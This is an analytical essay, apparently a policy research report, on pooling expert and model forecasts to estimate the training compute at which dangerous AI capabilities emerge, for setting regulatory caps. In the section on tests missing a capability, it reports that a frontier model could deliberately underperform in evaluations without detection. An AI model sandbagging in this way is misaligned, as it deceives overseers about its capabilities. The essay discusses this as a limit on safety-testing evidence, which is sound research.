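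More data on ordinary questions won't necessarily help. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Small differences in skill are also hard to detect. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the choice of which programs to include mattered far more than the difference between the professionals and the top ten. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters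 now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds.

### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress are more relevant here, and most from the past few years have underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

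Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected less, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026.

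The 2022 forecasting tournament had already shown the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 participants on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. But the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts.

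At least one forecast was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. According to Todd, forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

These results are weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, because a single acceleration in AI progress after 2024 made many forecasts wrong at once. The misses are close to one observation. Forecasters have also adjusted since then. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. A regulator who adjusts today's estimates for the errors of 2022 may be repeating a correction that forecasters have already made.

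However, averaging cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Wang and colleagues note that this rarely happens in practice, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. If every source is too high by one order of magnitude, every pool discussed so far will be as well.

In the illustrative example, correcting such an error would raise the chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP from 7.9% to 14.3% under the linear pool, from 2.4% to 7.1% under percentile averaging, and from 0.75% to 5.2% under the logarithmic pool. The narrower pools understate the risk by a larger factor because they allow less for errors the sources share. Trimming could worsen the understatement. It did well in the Covid projections, but in AI it would often have discarded the most optimistic forecasts, which included some of the most accurate.

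### From errors about dates to errors about compute

Forecasters who expect slow progress usually overestimate onset compute. A later forecast date converts to a larger training run because the projection includes more years of growth. Forecasters who underestimate algorithmic progress also reduce old anchor estimates too little when updating them. Both errors put too little probability on low compute values and set the cap too high.

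But the size of the error depends on why the forecast was late. In the invented projection used earlier, the largest run at the end of 2026 uses 10^26.5 FLOP, and both run size and algorithmic efficiency triple every year. A forecaster expects a dangerous capability at the end of 2029, but it arrives a year early.

| Invented example | Onset with late-2026 algorithms | Physical FLOP of the run that reaches it |
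| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast for the end of 2029 | 10^29.4 | 10^27.9 |
| Early because runs grew ninefold a year | 10^29.4 | 10^28.4 |
| Early because algorithms improved ninefold a year | 10^29.4 | 10^27.5 |
| Early because the capability needed less compute | 10^28.4 | 10^27.5 |

If companies built bigger runs, the forecaster was wrong about the date but right about the onset compute with 2026 algorithms. The run that reaches the capability is larger than expected because algorithms have had one year less to improve. If algorithms improved faster, the estimate for 2026 is still right, but a cap in physical FLOP would have to fall faster than planned. The original estimate of onset compute was wrong only in the last case, where it was off by a factor of nine.

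The evidence so far suggests that larger runs were not the main cause of the surprise. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 FLOP, which fits this view.

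Todd lists two further sources of progress that add little or nothing to training compute: letting models compute for longer while they answer, and giving them better tools and software. Both reduce the training a given capability requires. The forecasters' mistake about dates was therefore probably also partly a mistake about compute, and it made low caps look more cautious than they were.

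## Bayesian model averaging with little evidence

Every pool so far has kept the weights of the three illustrative sources fixed at one third. Bayesian model averaging lets data change the weights. It is a linear pool in which each source's weight is the probability that the source is right, given the data. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, set out the calculation, which has four steps:

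1. Give each source a starting weight w, the probability that it is right before anyone looks at the data.
2. Work out P, the probability that the source gave to the data.
3. Multiply w by P for each source, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. These are the new weights.
4. Update each source's own distribution on the data, and average the updated distributions with the new weights.

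For the first of three sources, the new weight is

w₁P₁ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃).

Statisticians usually have many outcomes to use in step 2. But for a capability that nobody has seen yet, the only direct data is non-occurrence evidence, the observation that models trained so far, up to a given amount of compute, have not shown it.

### No danger up to 10^25 FLOP

In the illustrative example, suppose tests show that no model trained with up to 10^25 FLOP has the dangerous capability, even with the algorithms of late 2026. A source's probability for this evidence is one minus its cumulative probability at 10^25 FLOP.

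| Illustrative source | Starting weight | Probability of the evidence | New weight | Updated chance at or below 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor model | 33.3% | 99.0% | 35.8% | 1.3% |
| Trend extrapolation | 33.3% | 99.99% | 36.2% | 0.6% |
| Expert judgment | 33.3% | 77.3% | 28.0% | 22.6% |

Averaging the last column with the new weights gives a 7.0% chance of an onset at or below 10^26 FLOP, down from 14.3% before the evidence. Keeping each weight at one third would give 8.2%, the same result found earlier for sources that update before pooling.

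The change of weights follows from Bayes' rule. If L is the likelihood of the evidence at each level of compute and P is the pool's probability for the evidence, the updated pool is

L × (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃) / P = (w₁P₁/P) × (Lf₁/P₁) + (w₂P₂/P) × (Lf₂/P₂) + (w₃P₃/P) × (Lf₃/P₃).

On the right, the first bracket in each term is a source's new weight and the second is its updated curve. This is why pooling first and updating afterwards also gives 7.0%. Both calculations assume that the sources had not already used the same evidence.

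The evidence barely distinguishes between the two higher sources. Their medians are four orders of magnitude apart, but the evidence had a probability of 99.0% under one and 99.99% under the other, so the ratio of their weights changes by only 1%. The evidence does not distinguish between still higher estimates, such as Cotra's long-horizon and evolution hypotheses, with medians of 10^38 and 10^41 FLOP, because a harmless run of 10^25 FLOP was practically certain under both.

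Only larger runs could distinguish between the sources with higher estimates. If tests cleared every model trained with up to 10^28 FLOP, the anchor model's weight would rise to 56% and the trend extrapolation's would fall to 31%. A cap is meant to prevent runs that large. Better algorithms would still let runs below the cap provide some evidence, but a regulator should expect the weights of the high sources to stay mostly as they were first set by judgment.

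The evidence changes the low end of the pooled estimate much more than it changes the model weights. The pool's 1st percentile rises from 10^22.7 to 10^25.2 FLOP, so a government that tolerates a 1% risk could set its cap about 300 times higher. Nearly all of this rise comes from ruling out thresholds below 10^25 FLOP. The cap therefore depends heavily on whether the evidence is sound and how much we can infer from it about compute levels just above those already tried.

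### Cotra's update

Cotra used the absence of transformative models as evidence about how much training compute they require, based on what companies had chosen to spend. The AlphaStar run used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that companies could have spent far more and would have done so if they had expected a transformative model in return. She concluded that the requirement was unlikely to be at AlphaStar's level or within a few orders of magnitude above it. She ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, left the probabilities above 10^27 unchanged, and interpolated evenly between them on a log scale, so a requirement of 10^25 FLOP kept half of its probability.

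This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's and less than 5% of each of the others'. Cotra noted that a hypothesis that loses probability this way also becomes less credible as a whole, which is step 3 of Bayesian model averaging, but she made that adjustment by judgment. With equal starting weights for her six hypotheses, the formula would lower the lifetime hypothesis from 17% to about 13%. She described the evidence as almost a factor of 2 against it, although a 30% loss is a factor of only 1.4. Her final weight was below 13%, partly for other reasons.

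The same update would remove much more today. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 exceeds the lifetime hypothesis's median in 2020 terms, so ruling out everything below it would remove more than half of what the first update left. At the slower gains that Cotra expected, the run is equivalent to only 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms, and the update would remove much less. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress as much as the estimates do.

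Old runs are weaker evidence when their compute is converted to newer algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 matches one trained with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. If the older model proved harmless, that shows only that the onset with late-2026 algorithms is above about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Improvements in later stages of training weaken the evidence further. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A regulator who had cleared the first model could not have assumed that the third was equally harmless.

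### Epoch AI's update

The Direct Approach model treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random process. Epoch AI assumed that it could arrive at any time, at a rate that grows with the size of the training runs under way. If R is the compute requirement and C the size of the runs, the rate is

(C / R)^0.3 per year.

When runs are as large as the requirement, the model expects one arrival a year, and each tenfold reduction in the size of the runs halves the rate. For a process of this kind, the chance that nothing arrives in t years is exp(−rate × t). Epoch AI updated on eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, so the likelihood of having seen no transformative AI is

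L(R) = exp(−[8 × (10^17/R)^0.3 + 2 × (10^23/R)^0.3 + (10^25/R)^0.3]).

For each possible compute requirement, the table shows the share of its probability that remains after each of the two updates, before rescaling. The largest training run was 10^23 FLOP in Cotra's update and 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's.

| Requirement compared with the largest run so far | Kept under Cotra's update | Kept under Epoch AI's update |
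| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times lower | 0% | 5% |
| Equal | 0% | 22% |
| 10 times higher | 25% | 46% |
| 100 times higher | 50% | 68% |
| 1,000 times higher | 75% | 82% |
| 10,000 times higher | 100% | 91% |

Epoch AI's update never rules out a level completely. That is reasonable if a capability needs luck or a good idea as well as compute, because a year of sufficiently large runs may not be long enough to find the right method. The choice of 0.3 as the exponent has a larger effect than Epoch AI suggests when it calls the choice merely a matter of smoothing. With an exponent of 1, a requirement ten times higher than the largest run would keep 90% of its probability instead of 46%.

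Either curve can replace the sharp cut-off in the illustrative example, with 10^25 FLOP as the largest harmless run.

| How the regulator reads the evidence (illustrative) | Expert's new weight | Chance at or below 10^25 | Chance at or below 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 33% | 7.9% | 14.3% |
| Sharp cut-off at 10^25 | 28% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Epoch AI's curve | 23% | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Cotra's curve, from 10^25 to 10^29 | 20% | 0% | 1.2% |

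The same evidence from harmless models gives a risk of 7.0% or 1.2% for a cap at 10^26 FLOP, depending only on how far above 10^25 FLOP we assume that evidence applies.

For a dangerous capability, the case for extending the update far above 10^25 is weak. Cotra's argument works because transformative AI would be enormously profitable, so companies had a strong incentive to look for it with bigger runs. Developers don't train bigger models to find out whether they help terrorists. If developers aren't trying to sell the capability, their failure to spend more is little evidence about what the next order of magnitude would produce. The sharp cut-off is closer to what tests have established, but it relies on the tests being right.

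### When tests can miss the capability

A harmless result can mean that the capability is absent or that the testers failed to bring it out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in adversarial tests of its ability to evade monitoring, the model can deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Weaker models are presumably worse at this, but testers can also miss a capability because they lack the right tools or prompts.

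Suppose the tests in the illustrative example had a one-in-five chance of missing the capability. An onset at or below 10^25 FLOP then keeps a fifth of its probability instead of none. The expert's weight falls to 29%, and the pooled probability of an onset rises from 0% to 1.7% at or below 10^25 and from 7.0% to 8.6% at or below 10^26. Each rise is less than two percentage points, but the 1st percentile drops from 10^25.2 to 10^24.3, so a government with a 1% tolerance would need a cap about seven times lower.

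### Has the danger already appeared?

The regulator's choice of capability determines whether there is any non-occurrence evidence to use, because some capabilities on the usual lists of dangers appeared in 2026.

The clearest case is hacking. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. By the time it released Astra in September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the "Critical" threshold.

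The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is more mixed. Anthropic uses two capability levels: at CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and at CB-2, it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

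| Capability | Finding in 2026 | What it implies for the onset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping to make a known weapon (CB-1) | Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as having it | Probably at or below those models' compute |
| Hacking at OpenAI's Critical level | Astra has it | At or below Astra's compute |
| Replacing the experts who develop new weapons (CB-2) | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 lacks it | Probably above that model's compute |
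| Replacing AI researchers | Anthropic judges that Opus 5 is not close | Above that model's compute |

Only the last two rows provide evidence of non-occurrence. A regulator who defines danger as broadly as Barnett does may have no such evidence left, in which case the update to 7.0% would be a mistake.

The compute behind these findings is mostly secret, but some of it seems to have been modest. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov thought it possible that Anthropic trained this model with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, a cap at 10^26 FLOP would be too high for anyone who regards CB-1 as the danger, regardless of the pooled distribution. IT之家 also reports that McCandlish said relying on a 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. That suggests the model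 behind the incident fell below the threshold.

### An observed onset

Once a model trained with C FLOP shows the capability, the onset with the algorithms of that date must be at or below C, so the distribution has no probability above C. The probability a source gave to this evidence is its cumulative probability at C. If models up to some lower level have proved harmless, it is instead the probability the source gave to the range between the two levels.

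Suppose that in the illustrative example, models up to 10^25 FLOP are harmless but a model trained with 10^26.5 FLOP has the capability. The anchor model had assigned a 2.4% probability to an onset between these two values, the trend extrapolation 3.0% and the expert 27.3%. With equal starting weights, the new weights are 7%, 9% and 84%. The chance that the onset is at or below 10^26 FLOP rises from 7.0% to 59%.

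So one positive finding moves the weights much more than any amount of harmless training at 10^25 FLOP could. The sources with high medians assigned near certainty to that harmless training, so observing it adds little to their weight, but they assigned a low probability to an onset below 10^26.5 FLOP, so observing one reduces their weight sharply. A regulator who updates in this way will see small, reassuring changes for years and then perhaps one very large change in the other direction. By then somebody will have trained the model, so the finding can guide a cap meant to stop others from repeating the run, but it comes too late to prevent the first one.

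The new weights also depend on how uncertain each source's estimate was. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose unknown quantity is probably between −1 and 1. Before seeing the data, an analyst describes the quantity with a normal curve centred on zero. Increasing the curve's standard deviation from 10 to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the fitted model's predictions, but it divides the model's weight by about 10 or 100. In the illustrative example, an expert with a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude instead of 2 would have received a weight of 73% instead of 84%, even though the capability appeared in a model of exactly the size that the expert had given as the median.

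### When no source is right

Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one source on the list is true. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out that standard software builds in this assumption, usually by giving every model the same starting weight. Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list, and M-open if it is missing and nobody can write it down. Onset compute looks M-open, since few people would claim that the anchor model, the trend extrapolation or the expert describes exactly how dangerous capabilities arise.

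Yao and colleagues show what goes wrong in a simple simulation. The data come from a normal curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidate models are normal curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. No candidate is right, but a mixture of the curves at 3 and 4 would predict well. Bayesian model averaging instead gives the curve at 3 an advantage over the curve at 4 that grows exponentially with the number of observations. If the observations average 3.4, the advantage is exp(0.1 × n) after n observations, which is about 150 to 1 after 50. With enough data, the curve at 3 has practically all the weight. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) describes the results of such a collapse as overconfident, because the method ends up choosing one model and discarding others that are almost as good.

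After one piece of non-occurrence evidence, a regulator's weights have hardly moved, so they aren't close to a collapse. The assumption still causes a problem because the weights must add up to one. The five percentage points that the expert loses after the harmless runs go to the anchor model and the trend extrapolation, though neither has predicted anything surprising. If all three sources are wrong, the expert's loss is no reason to trust the other two more. Reserving some probability for that case helps only if someone also states how likely the evidence would be in it.

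Stacking avoids the assumption. It is also a linear pool, but it chooses the weights that would have made the pool as a whole predict past outcomes best. For each outcome, the analyst fits every model to the rest of the data and records the density it gives to the outcome left out. The stacking weights are those that maximise the average of

log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃)

over all the outcomes, where p₁ is the density from the first model. In the simulation with eight curves, stacking kept a combination of models and predicted better than averaging except in extremely small samples. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends it for a system in which a language model writes the candidate models, since there is no reason to expect the true one among them.

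Duplicates don't affect stacking either. When Yao and colleagues added a second copy of the curve centred on 4, averaging doubled that curve's weight and predicted worse, while stacking's predictions didn't change. This would help in estimating onset compute, because several sources may be near-copies of one another.

But stacking needs outcomes, and Yao and colleagues found it unstable when there are very few. With only the harmless runs up to 10^25 FLOP to learn from, the weights would maximise

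log(0.990w₁ + 0.9999w₂ + 0.773w₃).

Stacking would put all the weight on the trend extrapolation, because it assigned the evidence a probability one percentage point higher than the anchor model did. The chance of an onset at or below 10^26 FLOP would then be 0.6%, taken entirely from one overly narrow curve. The mathematical case for stacking is also weaker here. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that, with enough data, stacking approaches the best Bayesian choice when a true model exists that people can conceive of but can't use directly. The proof does not extend to problems where nobody can specify the true model.

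Lesser capabilities could supply the missing outcomes. Each source could give a distribution for the training compute at which a model will first reach each of a dozen milestones likely to precede dangerous capabilities, such as reaching CB-2 or doing a month of a programmer's work unaided. Stacking could then weight the sources by how well they had predicted compute, which is more relevant here than how well they had predicted dates. Developers would have to disclose the training compute of the models that reached each milestone. The weights would still depend on the assumption that a source good at predicting the compute needed for these milestones is also good at predicting the compute needed for dangerous capabilities.

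## Setting the weights of model families by judgment

Unless a dangerous capability appears, the weights in a pooled estimate will stay close to the values somebody first chose. In *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool*, Genest and McConway (1990) prove a result about repeated updating that also shows the initial weights should be chosen carefully.

The choice of the expert's weight matters most in the illustrative example. If the anchor model and the trend extrapolation split the remaining weight equally, the linear pool's probability of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP is 2.7% when the expert's weight is 10%, 7.9% when it is one third and 11.6% when it is one half.

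### What a weight can mean

Read most literally, a weight is the probability that a source's assumptions are true. The linear pool then follows from the laws of probability. But Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, repeats an old worry that it's unclear what makes a probabilistic opinion correct. For example, an onset at 10^27 FLOP would be compatible with all three illustrative curves. This reading works better for a model based on a definite claim, such as "training needs year-long episodes", than for an expert's overall opinion.

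A weight can also express trust in an expert. Romeijn suggests a way to measure that trust for one expert and one yes-or-no question, such as whether the onset lies at or below 10^25 FLOP. The regulator imagines that the expert is firmly convinced one way or the other, and estimates two error rates: how often the expert would say no if the answer were yes, and how often the expert would say yes if it were no. The weight is one minus the sum of the two rates. With error rates of 30% and 20%, the weight is 50%, so the regulator moves halfway from their own probability to the expert's. An expert who would answer at random gets no weight.

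This is still linear pooling, with the regulator as one of the sources. It agrees with Bayes' rule only if the regulator expects beforehand that the expert's probability will, on average, equal the regulator's own, which is not the case if the regulator knows that the expert usually gives higher figures. When several forecasters have the same evidence but interpret it differently, Dietrich and List favour the geometric rule, which for whole distributions is the logarithmic pool.

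Finally, a weight can represent a share of independent information. In the earlier example of two forecasters who each see a separate clue and say 80%, the right answer was 94%. No positive weights that add up to one can produce 94% from two figures of 80%. The linear formula gives 94% if each forecaster has a weight of 0.735 and the starting probability of 50% has a weight of −0.47, but judging how much to trust each forecaster would not lead to those weights. When each source has private information, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities, after correcting for any opinion the sources all started from. If they started with no opinion, this is the product rule, in which every source has a weight of one. When the evidence partly overlaps, the best weights depend on the amount of overlap, which is the problem *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* addresses.

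| What the weight means | Rule | Weights in the illustrative example | Chance at or below 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the source is right | Linear pool | One third each | 7.9% |
| Skill at interpreting the same evidence | Logarithmic pool | One third each | 0.75% |
| Independent information | Product rule | One each | 0.001% |

Asking people for "weights" without saying which of these they should have in mind is therefore asking for trouble.

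A regulator might also want to trust the expert about compute levels near the frontier and the anchor model about much higher ones. Dietrich and List explain that a linear pool cannot do this, because weights that vary from event to event can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. The expert's 22.7% for "at or below 10^25" and the anchor model's 99.0% for "above 10^25" add up to about 122%.

### Cotra's weights

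The best-documented weights for estimates of training compute are Cotra's. Some summaries give other figures, but her original document has these:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 5% | Companies could already afford such runs, and models need far more examples than people do |
| Short horizon | 20% | Learning to predict what happens next may account for most of the training cost |
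| Genome | 10% | Researchers are unlikely to find a genome-like design soon, but the figure may show how much long-horizon data a model needs |
| Medium horizon | 30% | Training tricks could plausibly shorten a horizon of months to hours or days |
| Long horizon | 15% | What remained of the 80% for this hypothesis or a cheaper one |
| Evolution | 10% | What remained of the 90% for this hypothesis or a cheaper one |
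| None of these | 10% | Even evolution's computation might not be enough |

Cotra worked from the top down, first giving a 90% probability that evolution's computation or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms. One of her arguments was that the whole AlphaStar run used less computation than animal nervous systems performed in one second of evolutionary history, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. She then gave 80% to the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less computation, calling this a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. Finally, she divided the 80% among these hypotheses.

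She also said how far a reasonable person might depart from her figures. She thought 25% was defensible for "none of these" but could not see a case for 50%. She could imagine someone giving a probability as low as one third to the long-horizon hypothesis or something that needs less compute.

If someone did so and proportionally reduced the weights of the five hypotheses that imply less compute, every probability at the low end of the mixture would fall by a factor of about 2.4. That change is modest compared with the effect of choosing between the linear and logarithmic pools, which changes the illustrative risk at 10^25 FLOP by a factor of ten. The weight of the lifetime hypothesis matters more. Its median after Cotra's update is 10^28 FLOP, so moving ten percentage points of weight to it from the evolution hypothesis would add five percentage points to the chance of an onset at or below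 10^28 FLOP.

When Cotra assigned the weights, she discussed the top of the scale at greatest length and gave the lifetime hypothesis only a few lines. That was reasonable for a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, but someone setting a cap would need to put more effort into the low end. The 10% for "none of these" adds no weight there, because she placed all of it above the evolution hypothesis.

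### Epoch AI's review of ten forecasts

The nearest published precedent for pooling different kinds of sources is a 2023 review by Epoch AI, which pools dates for transformative or general AI rather than amounts of compute. Eight staff members weighted five models and five judgment-based forecasts. They estimated how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were "essentially accurate" and that each forecaster was well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI rescaled the answers to add up to one within each group and averaged them across the staff.

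Besides Cotra's model, the models included Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which treat AI research as a long series of failed attempts and estimate the chance that the next one succeeds. The insights-based model extrapolates the rate of important discoveries. Another model estimates when somebody could simulate a human brain in detail, and the last is based on how often the world economy has moved to a much faster mode of growth. The judgment-based forecasts came from an AI Impacts survey of 738 machine-learning researchers, the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, Cotra in 2022, and the writer Holden Karnofsky.

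| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median | Average weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's model | 8% | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Brain simulation | 1% | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Changes in economic growth | 3% | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| **Models, linear pool** | 8% | 27% | 2089 | |
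| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Cotra's own forecast | 15% | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| **Forecasts, geometric mean of odds** | 25% | 57% | 2045 | |

Epoch AI combined the models by one rule and the forecasters' judgments by another because the weights had a different meaning in each case. Each model starts from different assumptions, so the staff treated its weight as the probability that those assumptions hold and pooled the models linearly. The forecasters had already considered everything they knew, including some of the models, so Epoch AI combined their odds, which it regarded as the best practice for such forecasts.

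Among the models, all the staff gave most of the weight to Cotra's model and the semi-informative priors together, but they split it very differently. Respondent 3 gave Cotra's model 0.83 and the semi-informative priors 0.08, while respondent 5 gave them 0.14 and 0.43. Applying each person's weights to the figures in the table gives a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 for respondent 3 and 16% for respondent 5. The average weights give 29%, slightly above the published 27%, probably because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before pooling. The weights hardly matter for the judgment-based forecasts, which agree much more closely, and all eight sets of weights give between 54% and 59% by 2050.

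Epoch AI concluded that the pooled dates were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method. But the chance by 2050 falls only from 29% to 24% when the geometric mean of odds replaces the linear pool of the models, a much smaller change than swapping one respondent's weights for another's. The method affects the median more. Averaging the models' medians would give a date after 2100 instead of 2089, because three of the five are after 2100 and one of those is after 3000.

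Epoch AI's conclusion applies better to caps. The two rules give similar answers for the models' 2050 probabilities, which range from 8% to 47%, but very different answers for the illustrative sources' probabilities at 10^25 FLOP, which range from 0.009% to 22.7%.

One reader of the forum version that Epoch posted wished it were easier to tell how independent the sources were, and a regulator would face the same problem. Cotra, for instance, appears in both the group of models and the group of judgment-based forecasts, and her forecast uses an updated version of her model.

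Another reader pointed out that the two groups' pooled medians are 44 years apart and asked how much weight each group should get. Epoch AI had not assigned weights to the groups. Weighting them equally would give a 42% chance by 2050, and Cotra's model and forecast together would get about a third of the total weight.

The third problem is that brain simulation is a separate route to transformative AI, not a rival theory about the same route. If several routes are open, the onset is whichever comes first, and weights are the wrong tool. Suppose each illustrative source described a separate, independent route to the dangerous capability. The chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP would be one minus the chance that every route needs more:

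1 − 0.990 × 0.9999 × 0.773 = 23.4%.

That is three times the linear pool's figure and higher than any single source's. Before anyone sets weights, someone has to decide whether the sources compete or describe different ways the danger could arise. Epoch AI replied that several of the other models already implicitly cover brain simulation.

### Pooling in two stages

Each kind of source usually has several members, but a regulator might have five trend extrapolations, one anchor model and one expert. Giving all seven equal weight lets the method with the most publications dominate the pool. In the illustrative example, counting the trend extrapolation five times and the other two sources once would lower the linear pool's probability of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP from 7.9% to 3.4%. Counting the expert five times instead would raise it to 16.3%.

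Two-stage pooling avoids this. The regulator first combines the sources within each model family, then combines the families. With equal weights per family, both cases give 7.9% again. Equal weights per source are better only if each new member of a family adds about as much information as a new method would, which seems unlikely for models fitted to the same benchmark scores.

If both stages are linear, the result is a linear pool in which each source's weight is its family's weight multiplied by its share within the family. Using a different rule within families can change the answer. Suppose the illustrative expert is two people with medians of 10^24.5 and 10^28.5 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude. Averaging their percentiles restores the original expert's curve and leaves the final figure at 7.9%, while averaging their probabilities raises it to 11.0%. A gap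 of four orders of magnitude looks more like disagreement than noise, so 11.0% is the better figure here.

The theory supports some structure of this kind. Dietrich and List note that when some sources share information that the others lack, neither the geometric rule nor multiplication is correct, and we need a more complicated rule that combines the sources step by step.

The regulator still has to draw the boundaries between families, and should justify them as carefully as the weights. Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from a scaling law but relies on a staff poll for its most important input, so it could count as an extrapolation or as expert judgment. Splitting a family also gives it more weight. If the regulator counted company experts and outside experts as two families, and both held the illustrative expert's view, the chance would rise from 7.9% to 11.6%. If it instead split trend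 extrapolations in the same way, the chance would fall to 5.9%.

### Weights from test questions

Cooke's method, known as the Classical Model, replaces judgments about trust with scores on test questions that his panels answer, often only ten. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes the two-part scoring.

The accuracy score compares where the true answers fell with where they should have fallen. If experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, 5% of the answers should fall below the lowest, 45% in each middle range and 5% above the highest. The mismatch is

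2N × sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in a range and p is the share that should have. The score is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large. With ten questions, an expert whose answers fall five and five in the middle ranges scores 0.55. With two answers too low and two too high, and the rest evenly split, the score is 0.10. With three at each end, it is 0.002.

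The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are. Within a panel it usually varies by less than a factor of three, whereas accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, so it depends mostly on accuracy. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the method combines the other experts' distributions in a linear pool. When analysts choose the cut-off that gives the pool its best score, often only one or two experts keep any weight.

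An "expert" in this method can also be a computer model, so a regulator could test anchor models and trend extrapolations in the same way. Suppose the illustrative anchor model and the expert both scored 0.55 and the trend extrapolation scored 0.002. If we ignore the information scores, the chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP would be 11.8%. If four of the expert's ten answers had instead fallen outside the stated range, the chance would be 4.3%.

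The evidence that experts differ in skill is strong. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, studied 530 experts in 49 panels. They repeatedly shuffled each panel's answers among its members to see how much the scores would vary by luck. In 20 panels, the real average accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled averages, though luck alone would produce this in only two or three. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 panels on questions not used to set the weights.

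Performance weights helped mainly by narrowing the distributions. On the held-out questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and a perfectly accurate source would average 0.5. Both scores are good, but someone setting a compute cap may care more about not missing danger that begins at low compute than about having a narrow distribution.

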